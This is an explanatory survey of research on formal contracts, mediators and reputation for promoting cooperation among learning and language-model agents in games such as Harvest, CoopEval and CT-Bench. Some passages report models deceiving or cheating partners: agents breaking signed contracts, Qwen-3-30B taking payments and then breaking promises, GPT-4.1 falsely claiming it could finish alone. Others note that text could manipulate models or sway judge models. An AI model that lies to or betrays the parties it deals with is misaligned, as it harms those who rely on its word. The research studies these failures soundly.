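The resource game is Harvest, in which agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth one unit of reward. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so an agent that picks a sparse patch clean reduces future harvests for everyone. A contract in this game is a single number between 0 and 10. Whenever an agent picks an apple with fewer than four other apples within a radius of five, it pays that amount, which the other agents share equally. If the payment is above 1, the agent loses more than it gains from the apple.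 The contract works like a harvest cap, except that it limits where agents pick instead of how many apples they take. A program can check it exactly because the simulation records every apple and move.

The contract only roughly approximates good management, since it doesn't limit how fast agents pick from dense patches. The set of possible contracts, which vary by only one number, is also far more limited than the theorem assumes, so the proof doesn't guarantee that Harvest agents will reach the best possible total.

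In Cleanup, a pollution game, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent would rather pick apples while another cleans. The contract therefore uses the opposite kind of payment: an agent is paid for the pollution it clears, and the others split the payment. Agents pay one another even when the contract works as intended, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the threat of payment is enough.

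Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracting with three alternatives:

- Agents learn separately, each for its own reward and with no contracts.
- One central learner controls all the agents and maximises their total reward.
- Agents can give one another reward during the game (a method called gifting), but can't make the gift conditional by agreement.

The central learner has no conflict of interest, so it shows what is possible without one, although it must learn to control every agent at once. Gifting tests whether payments alone are enough. A selfish agent has little reason to keep giving if the recipient is not obliged to do anything in return.

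Contracts raised total reward above what selfish agents achieved without them. Christoffersen's thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (2024), reaches the same conclusion for games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to pollution management. The paper presents its results in charts without a table of numbers, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

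These results depended on how the agents were trained. Agents often fail to discover the benefits of contracts when the contracting stage is simply added to the game and they learn to contract and play at the same time.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why (again with new calculations). At the start of training, both agents act more or less at random. Two random agents average 2.25 each, both without a contract and with t = 3, because the payments only move reward between them. Their average rewards therefore give them no reason to prefer signing or refusing. Suppose one agent then learns to defect while the other still acts at random. The defector averages 3 without the contract and 1.5 with it, so it learns to refuse. Once it always refuses, neither agent gets any more practice under the contract, and they never learn that both could earn 3.

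Larger groups make this worse because every agent has to accept. If one of eight agents makes a proposal and each of the other seven accepts half the time, the contract takes effect in one game in 128.

Christoffersen and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting training into two phases, a method they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the software picks contracts at random and imposes them without negotiation, and the agents learn how to act under each one. In the second, the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept, now that they know how the game will go under each.

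The proof uses the same order, first covering what happens after signing and then who will sign. "Multi-objective" in the name comes from a related technique, in which one agent trains on many combinations of goals and is told each time which combination counts. In MOCA, the contract takes the place of the combination of goals.

In MOCA, the more contracts there are, the less practice the agents get with each, so the designer must balance the value of the best contract in the set against the chance that the agents will learn to use it. Haupt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The first phase also needs a trainer who can impose random contracts on every agent. That is easy in a simulator, but companies with competing agents would have to agree to train them together, or each would have to build a good enough imitation of the others. Christoffersen's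 thesis leaves larger groups of agents to future work.

### Early contracts between language-model agents

An agent trained with MOCA can handle only the contracts it was trained on. Because a language model can read a new contract, it may not need MOCA's first phase, so researchers soon tested contracts with language-model agents too.

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) added a way to negotiate contracts and a mechanism for judging them to Voyager, a language-model agent built to play the video game Minecraft. In one published negotiation over emeralds and diamonds, an agent accepts a split of 37 emeralds to 41 because the other agent will have to do the extra work of mining diamonds. That reason did not come from a payoff table, and the learners in Harvest could not have expressed it because their contracts consist of one number.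 The system needs a judge to decide what contracts written in words require. Yocum and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and say only that they provide evidence that contracts help.

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to the original experiments and reused their contracts, which they call commitment devices, for the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and Harvest. In each round, the software picks an agent at random to propose the size of a payment, the group votes, and the software transfers the money at the end. GPT-4 played all the agents in the main tests.

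| Game | Runs | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Public goods, five agents | 10 | 60 | 84 |
| Harvest, four agents | 5 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

All three totals rose, but the prisoner's dilemma figure is hard to interpret. In the published example, two coconut sellers earn $20 each if both set a low price and $10 each if both set a high one. A seller that sets a high price alone earns $30 and leaves the other with nothing. No outcome gives the pair more than $40, so full cooperation would double the total from $20, but the table shows it tripling to 60. The 60 must come from different payoffs or from an error.

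In this public goods game, each agent can invest up to 100 tokens and the pool grows by 20 per cent, so the total reward is a fifth of what the agents invest. The published total rewards were 60 without contracts and 84 with them, which works out to average investments of 60 and 84 tokens per agent. The agents invested everything in 80 per cent of the runs with contracts. In one of the other runs, an agent refused the contract and invested nothing, and the rest followed its example until the group gave up on contracts.

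The published examples suggest that the payments may not be what made the agents cooperate. For the coconut sellers, GPT-4 proposed a penalty of $15, which is enough because anything above $10 works. For the public goods game, it proposed that anyone investing less than the full $100 should pay the others $50. With five investors, an agent that invests nothing saves $76 after allowing for its smaller share of the pool, so it would still gain $26 after paying the fine. A $50 fine is enough only if there are two investors, and the example prompt didn't include the number. If the agents often set fines this low and still invested everything, something other than the fine was persuading them, perhaps the proposal itself or a general tendency to cooperate.

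Yan and colleagues describe contracts as requiring unanimous consent, but their published prompt for the public goods game requires only a majority. A majority vote can bind an agent to a contract it rejected, which the original design does not allow, but it also prevents one agent from blocking a contract that the others want.

Harvest was harder for the models. With contracts, the apples lasted an average of 18 rounds instead of 13, and total reward rose by a third. But GPT-4 agents several times proposed or accepted a contract that restricted picking, then picked anyway and incurred the penalty. Agents running on GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 rarely did this, mostly because they turned down more contracts. When the penalty was above 1, GPT-4 lost reward each time it broke the contract, so these breaches look more like poor planning than cheating. GPT-4 sometimes failed to meet the theorem's assumption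 that an agent that signs a contract understands what it will then be best to do.

Yan and colleagues also ran Harvest with contracts available to only half of the agents. Surprisingly, those agents averaged 1.43 more units of reward than the other half, even though outsiders should be able to profit from the members' restraint. The contracts may have helped members spread out, so that each could look after its own patch. The advantage shrank as the outsiders began to suspect an alliance and picked everything within reach. They did the same when the experimenters explained the contracts in advance. Total reward was 11.8, between the totals with no contracts and with contracts for all agents.

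Yan and colleagues then let the agents in Harvest offer contracts to particular partners and choose how many rounds a contract would last. The agents did worse as the number of decisions grew, although the reasoning of Haupt and colleagues implies that a wider choice should lead to higher rewards. The two findings are compatible because their theorem is about agents in equilibrium, and GPT-4 was not finding the equilibrium. Narrow contracts may also be more secure. Yan and colleagues warn that an opponent could use text to manipulate a language model, and suggest limiting the possible contracts and checking them formally.

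The evidence from both papers is thin. Yan and colleagues set the models to give almost the same answer to the same prompt every time, so their five or ten runs may be nearly identical. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may well handle more complicated contracts, including ones they design themselves.

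## Payment contracts proposed and chosen by language models

In their tests, Yan and colleagues fixed what a contract could charge for, and the agents chose only the amount. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let newer models set a payment for every action in a game and vote on one another's drafts. It also tested the same models in the same games under other arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile, so the contracts can be compared directly with those arrangements.

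The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points. Nearly every combination of models played each game three times, and the agents made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

### Four games without an agreement

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
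- In the public goods game, three agents each keep a point or contribute it to a pool that grows by half and pays out equally. They get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller does best to undercut the other slightly, and this reasoning leads both down to 2.
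- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, while the business decides whether to share its returns. Investing and sharing gives 10 points each. If the business keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0, so a wary investor holds back and both end with 4.

When the agents played once with no further arrangement, the recent models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason cooperate less, but here the recent models without reasoning defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

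### From a draft to a contract

Each agent first drafts a contract by writing a whole number beside every action. If the number is positive, an agent that takes the action receives that many points, which the others pay in equal shares. If it is negative, the agent pays the others. The agents then see all the drafts and approve as many as they like. The draft with the most approvals wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The winning contract takes effect only if every agent then chooses to sign it.

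The payments work as they do between learning agents, and in this prisoner's dilemma a contract only needs to list a payment of 0 for "cooperate" and −2 for "defect". Approval voting helps because agents can approve every good draft instead of guessing which of several similar ones the others will choose. The group therefore needs only one competent drafter.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker here than with a single proposer, where every equilibrium was the best for the group. Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. If every agent prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, the game with contracts has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. But everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium.

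### A mediator, a repeated game and a reputation

The same theorem covers three alternatives. One is a mediator, a program that an agent can let choose its move. A public plan sets out what the mediator will do for the agents that delegate, depending on how many do. Agents draft these plans and vote on them as they do with contracts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan for the mediator is to cooperate if both agents delegate to it and to defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse for an agent than defecting. If the partner also delegates, both get 2 instead of 1 or less, and if the partner acts alone, the mediator defects as the agent would have. The agents transfer no points to each other, but they have to give up control of their moves.

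In the repeated game, the same agents meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. Under reputation, agents get new partners every round and see those partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows the records of the partners' earlier partners, and so on. (For these two, the theorem also requires that the game is likely enough to continue, and it needs the fuller version of reputation.)

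The table puts results on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from the paper, and the others are new calculations from its average payoffs.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |
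| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partners' records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |

Contracts came first overall, but nearly all of their lead over the mediator came from the public goods game, the only one with three players. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Under a plan that contributes only if all three agents delegate, one such failure spoils the outcome for everyone. A contract avoids this problem if it makes contributing each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the trust game, repeating the game worked better than a contract.

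### Which models gained from the contracts

| Model | None | Contract | Mediator | Repetition | Reputation, partners' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
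| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

These scores measure points earned, not how often a model cooperated. Under a contract, a model can score above 1 by collecting payments, and a cooperative model can score badly because it makes payments. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. The six models together averaged 1.44 out of a possible 1.5. Payments between models don't change the group average, so the agents were mostly cooperating, while Claude lost points to the others through payments.

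Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62 points, so a few games with very large payments may account for most of the loss. The rules don't limit the payments an agent can write into a draft.

### Bad drafts, refusals and defection

Agents sometimes drafted contracts that gave too little incentive to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each draft, if in force, would make cooperation the best choice whatever the others did. In the public goods game 94 per cent of drafts met this test, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81 per cent did. In the trust game, 83 per cent of Claude's drafts met it, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

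The size of the temptation may explain the difference. A business that keeps the investor's money gains 10 points, so a contract has to pay it at least 10 points more for sharing than for keeping, compared with 1 point more for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. (This is a new calculation from the payoffs.) The traveller's dilemma is difficult for a different reason. A modest penalty for undercutting is enough to keep two sellers at a price of 5 once each expects the other to stay there. Making 5 the best price whatever the other seller does takes larger penalties, and those in Claude's drafts were usually only large enough to work when each seller expected the other to stay at 5.

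Refusals were less of a problem. At least one proposal won every agent's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, except for contracts in the trust game. Once a contract had won the vote, all the agents signed it even more often.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B occasionally defected after signing a contract. GPT-4o may have done so because agents could submit probabilities instead of a single action. In other parts of the experiment, it sometimes recognised the best action but mixed in others to "stay unpredictable", which doesn't help when a fixed payment rewards one action. Both models also did poorly with contracts in a fifth game, the stag hunt, in which cooperating is already the best reply to a partner that cooperates. Every other arrangement solved that game for them, so contracts may confuse weaker models.

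### Why changing partners undermines cooperation

An agent that cheats a regular partner will meet that partner again and can be punished then. When partners change, strangers have to punish the cheater, which can damage their own records. Suppose agent A cheats agent B, and agent C then refuses to cooperate with A. An agent that later meets C and sees only C's record will see that C defected, but not that C was punishing A for cheating.

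The fuller records should solve this. In the proof, an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against partners who are in good standing, so C keeps its own. But each agent has to work out who is in good standing from a branching history, and the models did worse with more information. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra detail may become clutter, and points out that the agents had no way to agree on how to read a record.

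The models punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Agents therefore gained little by cooperating to build a good record. The models expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other arrangement.

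In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' records, average payoffs rose from 1.32 to 1.54 when the chance of another round fell from 90 to 70 per cent, although a shorter expected future should make a good reputation less valuable. The scoring may partly explain this. Every game lasts a fixed number of rounds, and the score weights later rounds by the chance of reaching them. The first round therefore counts for about 30 per cent of the score when that chance is 70 per cent, but little more than 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If cooperation fades as records build up, payoffs will be higher in the 70 per cent game even if the agents behave identically in both.

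### Selection for individual payoff

Operators are likely to copy the agents that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly multiplying each model's share by exp(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescaling the shares to add up to one. Over 1,000 steps, the average score with no arrangement fell from 0.072 to 0.021. It rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with a mediator.

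Without an arrangement, a cooperator earns less than a defector against the same partners, so selection removes it. With repetition, the result depends on who else is in the population. Take the prisoner's dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round, and suppose that some agents always defect while the rest cooperate until a partner defects. Two of the cooperators average 2 points a round. A defector averages 1.4 against a cooperator, which averages 0.8 in return, and two defectors average 1. If a share q of the population are cooperators, they earn more than the defectors when

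2q + 0.8(1 − q) > 1.4q + (1 − q),

which holds when q is above one quarter. (This is a new calculation.) Selection would therefore strengthen cooperation in a population that already has enough conditional cooperators, and destroy it in one that has too few.

A model can also do well at first by exploiting partners that later disappear. In one published run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

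The scores are near-perfect because models drop out, not because they learn to cooperate. The simulation also doesn't let a developer train a new agent to exploit the remaining models, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to later work.

### What the contracts take for granted

The software in these games detects every action and always transfers the points owed. No agent can hide a defection, run out of points or dispute what a clause means. Points are also worth the same to every agent, whereas Tewolde and colleagues note that many real goods can't compensate another party as easily.

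Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that real contracts will always have gaps, so agents also need to care about one another's welfare. In their example, two firms' AI agents build software together. A contract can require some contribution, but it can't measure effort, so each agent does as little as the contract allows.

Their theorem rests on a condition they call strict incontractibility. It requires that, whatever contract the designer writes, there is some chance of a situation in which selfish agents have no equilibrium that is best for the group. If so, the expected loss to the group is at least

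p × γ,

where p is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss from any outcome short of the best.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, so the main question is when the condition holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds when a breach leaves the same evidence as compliance, and when the gain from a breach is larger than any penalty the contract can impose, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a charge of at most 0.5. The condition fails if a contract can observe everything that matters and charge enough for it. *CoopEval* lets its contracts do both, so its high scores don't contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the loss is large, since both p and γ can be tiny.

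Huang and colleagues propose agents that maximise

own payoff + λ × the group's total payoff,

where λ measures how prosocial the agent is. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 + 4λ to such an agent and defecting is worth 3 + 3λ, so it cooperates once λ reaches 1. The threshold is the same against a defector. No one has to observe or charge anything, but the agents themselves must know which action is best for the group.

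### Testing prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues first tested five models in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt with hidden effort. Each agent chose whether to cooperate and how hard to work, but contracts could cover only whether it cooperated. The researchers told selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's. With enforced contracts, selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 82 per cent of the time but reached the best outcome in only 39 per cent of games. Prosocial agents reached the best outcome almost every time, even without a contract.

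That measure counts near misses as failures. Selfish agents with contracts earned 63 per cent as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 per cent as much in the stag hunt. Models given neither a selfish nor a prosocial instruction reached the best outcome in 87 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas with enforced contracts, compared with 9 per cent without contracts. So a contract with gaps may still be enough for a model not told to be selfish.

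The second test used GovSim's 12-month fishery, where the five agents could adopt a rule by majority vote. Software enforced the rule in some runs but not in others. Averaged over all the contract settings, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones added about 120 fish to the group's total and made the fishery last about four months longer. The total can reach 600 when the stock doubles every month. Unenforced rules added about 30 fish. Enforced rules reduced the total by about 28 when regrowth was predictable, although the fishery tended to last longer.

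The enforced rules did badly because the agents set caps far below what the lake could sustain and seldom raised them, renegotiating in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the current rule was wasteful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could have written the ideal rule for a lake with predictable regrowth, so this result reflects poor drafting and doesn't support the theorem. Selfish agents still tried to exceed their cap in 28 per cent of rounds under enforced rules, but the software cut their catches back to the limit.

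The fishery prompt also gave the prosocial agents kinder values and stated that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, they would "get 50 as reward". An agent that believes this no longer has a conflict of interest with the others, so the experiment compares contracts that manage a social dilemma with a prompt that removes it.

Tewolde argues for mechanisms from the position of a platform operator. Agents arrive from different companies, and the operator can't assume that they all have the same moral instructions, or that an agent instructed to give up payoff will still do so under pressure to earn more. A contract or mediator can make cooperation worthwhile to an agent that cares only about itself.

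Huang and colleagues accept part of this. They found that a single selfish agent can make a fishery of prosocial agents collapse, and that it gains more than the others when it has no rival exploiters. They also estimated how prosocial each of five models was without special instructions. Four scored close to zero, and only GPT-4o scored clearly above it, although its choices were also the most random. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o was likewise the only model that often cooperated without an arrangement, and it was the one that selection eliminated. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code for prosocial preferences before agreeing to work together.

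## The same bargain written in code and in plain language

Each contract in *CoopEval* lists one payment per action, so software can carry it out without interpreting anything. When agents bargain in ordinary English, something has to turn their conversation into binding terms. A program can store the terms as a structured record and execute them, or a judge can read the conversation and rule on each case as it arises. Tim Wyse and colleagues compare these approaches in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a test environment called CT-Bench.

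### Crossing the board

Two agents, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, an agent must give up one chip of that square's colour. The start and the goal are green, and of the other 14 squares, seven are red and seven are blue. Red has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue has 14 blue and 2 green, so neither can enter squares of the other's colour without help.

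An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. The shortest route takes six moves, which leaves 10 of the 16 chips, so each agent can score 70 and the pair 140. According to the prompt, each agent is selfish and should cooperate only if it strictly benefits. The prompt also lists the best route for both agents, so the results depend more on bargaining than on finding a path.

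The 80 boards differ in how much the agents need each other:

- On 20 independent boards, each agent can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

### Promises to pay later

In one version of the game, the agents swap chips immediately. Wyse and colleagues focus on another, called Pay-for-Partner, in which an agent promises to pay for some of its partner's later moves. When the partner tries to make one of those moves, the agent can still refuse to pay. Refusing saves the agent 5 points, and the partner may lose its whole score. Once an agent no longer needs its partner's chips, it has no selfish reason to keep its promise.

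CT-Bench is based on Colored Trails, a game that researchers have used since 2004. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes a version in which people and programs agreed to exchange chips but could then send fewer than they had promised, or none. In theory, self-interested players never keep such agreements. Programs that followed the theory usually failed to reach the goal when they played against people. A program that learned how far people keep their word outscored human players in Lebanon, Israel and the United States. However, *An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) reports that players in Lebanon took advantage of a program that was too dependable.

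Without a contract, the language models in CT-Bench broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. A version of that model broke the fewest promises in the one-round games of Shi and colleagues, but in CT-Bench keeping a promise meant agreeing to give up a chip. A model's record in one game may not predict its behaviour in another well.

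In most games, each model played against a copy of itself. Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the mutually dependent boards, with 20 games for each row and type of contract. The last column shows scores under a software-enforced contract.

| First mover, partner | Promises kept | Scores without a contract | Scores with an enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5 | 78%, 100% | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
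| Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 | 100%, 70% | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-30B | 27%, 0% | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 6%, 79% | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

Haiku kept every promise to GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 broke about a quarter of its own, and Haiku finished 7 to 9 points behind. This looks like a milder form of what happened to the dependable program in Lebanon. The enforced contract removed the gap but lowered the pair's total by 10 to 14 points, so enforcement doesn't always help agents that would mostly have cooperated anyway.

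With Qwen-3-30B the contract made a far larger difference. When Qwen moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, reached the goal and stopped paying. When it moved second, it turned down offers that both agents needed. (It refused to honour promises 96 times in the 20 games that it opened, although its partner needed only two chips per game. Some of these may be repeated refusals of the same promise, which would inflate its rate.)

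### One agreement in two forms

The agents negotiate contracts before anyone moves. Red speaks first, and if they have not agreed after eight turns, they play without a contract. In one published negotiation, two copies of GPT-4.1 bargain over a mutually dependent board, where neither can finish alone. Red first offers a red chip for a square that is actually blue. Blue points out the mistake and falsely claims that it could finish alone, which Red believes. Red's next offer leaves out one of the two red squares on Blue's route, and Blue notices this too.

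They finally agree that Blue will supply the chips for three blue squares on Red's route. In return, Red will supply the chips for two red squares on Blue's route and for Blue's last step, onto the green goal. Each agent gives three chips and receives three, so both can finish with 70 points.

In the compiled version of the contract, a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns these terms into a record that lists, for each square, who gives a chip, who receives it and the chip's colour. The contract takes effect once both agents confirm the record. When Blue enters the first red square on its route, the software takes the red chip needed for the move from Red, and Red can't refuse.

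If the giver has no chip of the right colour, its score immediately drops to zero. Red has only two green chips, one that it needs for its own last step and one that it owes to Blue. If Red had traded away one of these chips, worth 5 points, and then finished, it would have lost its entire score when Blue reached the goal.

The same negotiation could also serve as a plain-language contract. The agents then have no record to confirm, and the system keeps the whole conversation. Each time an agent tries to move, the judge model rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. When Blue tries to enter the first red square, the judge has to find the final terms among the abandoned offers. If it decides that the agreement covers the square, the chip changes hands automatically, as in the compiled version. If not, Blue can't enter without a red chip of its own.

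Both forms are binding, but the compiled contract settles its meaning before play and the plain-language one leaves that until somebody moves.

A third contract doesn't mention squares at all. The agents agree that one will give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, and software makes the transfer at the end. This is a side payment for helping. It has to be large enough to work, and on one mutually dependent board GPT-4.1 proposed 10 points each way. Paying for the two squares that the partner needs also costs 10 points, so the deal would compensate an agent for helping without leaving it any better off. (This is a new calculation from the scoring rules.)

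### What the contracts changed

The table shows the two agents' combined score in Pay-for-Partner games between identical models. Scores are shares of the maximum of 140, averaged over all 80 boards. If only one agent finishes, by the shortest route and without help, the pair scores 0.5.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | No contract | Compiled | Plain language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
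| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| All six | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The compiled contract raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without a contract. The other three had less room to improve, and their scores hardly changed.

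On the mutually dependent boards, both agents reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, where they were free to break their promises. That rose to 79 per cent with the compiled contract but fell to 46 per cent with the plain-language one, even though it was enforced.

When the agents swapped chips immediately, the compiled contract raised the average score only from 0.81 to 0.84. Agents can't break a promise in an immediate swap, which suggests that much of the contract's value in the other version comes from replacing unreliable promises.

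Most of these results come from one run per board. Wyse and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1 games five times, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, although the share of plain-language games in which both agents finished varied by 10 percentage points. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle a plain-language contract better. Adding a third player or a second game with the same partner could also change the results.

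### Why the plain-language contract did worse

The plain-language contracts covered as much of the board as the compiled ones. On mutually dependent boards, both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each agent. Each agent needed two chips from its partner, so the agents still had to arrange the rest during play.

Agents under the plain-language contract proposed 1.4 further deals per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under the contract compiled into code. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract in their reasoning 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under the compiled version. Wyse and colleagues conclude that agents rely too heavily on a plain-language contract.

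The written record may prevent this. An agent with a list of covered squares can see that it is still one chip short, which is harder to spot in a long conversation full of rejected offers. Confirming the record also gives both agents a chance to catch misunderstandings. They accepted only 80 per cent of compiled contracts and 87 per cent of plain-language ones, perhaps because this step exposed some misunderstandings. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the agents the list while still having the judge enforce the conversation.

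Errors by the judge probably had little effect. Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes among the 1,155 moves the judge approved, and each time it had confused a square with one nearby. That count excludes moves the judge wrongly refused, which matter more because they can strand an agent. But in the games with immediate swaps, agents made about as many moves under plain-language contracts as under compiled ones, so wrongful refusals were probably uncommon.

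### Leaving the meaning to a judge

It is easy to tell whether an agreement covers a particular square, but many contracts raise harder questions. In a real American case, a contractor had insurance for "landscaping", and the parties disputed whether that included installing a trampoline in the ground. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 language models 138 insurance scenarios of this kind, wording each question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", or asked whether the model agreed that the customer was covered. Such small changes could reverse a model's answer. The models' answers also matched those of ordinary readers only moderately at best.

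These models, too, date from 2025 or earlier. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with a stake in the outcome could exploit the sensitivity to wording. The risk seems greater when self-interested agents write the contract themselves, because each could choose phrases likely to sway the judge later.

Agreements written in code need no judge during play. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, researcher Samuele Marro describes language-model agents that write their agreements in a programming language and deploy them as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. He says nobody can undermine this enforcement, but he gives no figures.

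Perfect enforcement doesn't make the terms sensible. If Blue had accepted Red's second offer in the negotiation above, the software would have carried it out exactly and left Blue one red chip short of the goal. A judge might have worked out what the agents meant, but a judge with that much freedom is harder to predict. Wyse and colleagues accept that compiled contracts may do less well when the agents can't foresee every outcome.

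### When one agent needs the other more

On asymmetric boards, Red has little reason to sign a contract unless it would score more than it can alone. Suppose Red can score 70 points alone and Blue needs one red chip. Red loses 5 points by giving up the chip, so it gains only if Blue supplies the chips for at least two squares in return. With two squares, Red would finish with 75 points instead of 70, and Blue with 65 instead of 0. (These figures are new calculations and assume that both take a shortest route.) To use Blue's chips, though, Red has to change its route to cross blue squares.

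Few agents found deals like this. Without a contract, no model did better on any asymmetric board than both agents could have done alone. With the compiled contract, both agents gained on 6 per cent of these boards. Blue's average score rose by 68 per cent, while Red's didn't change significantly. In about half of the contracts, each agent paid for the same number of squares. Those terms give Blue the help it needs but give Red nothing extra. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to plan a contract and a new route at the same time.

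Points are easier to bargain over, and Red used its advantage more often when the agents negotiated in points. On 39 per cent of asymmetric boards, only one agent was to receive points from the other. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for the single red chip that Blue needed. Blue offered 5, which was what the chip was worth to Red. Red came down to 18. Blue asked for 15 but said in the same message that it would accept 18 if Red refused, and Red refused. If both then took a shortest route, Red would finish with 83 points and Blue with 57.

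Red also has the advantage of speaking first. Even on boards where neither agent was in a stronger position, it got about 60 per cent of the points the agents agreed to transfer.

Blue does better when Red can't see how much Blue needs help. Wyse and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 by hiding each agent's position, goal, chips and best route from the other. On asymmetric boards, Red's average net gain from a points contract fell from 12.9 points to 5.1.

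## Penalties and deposits fixed before play

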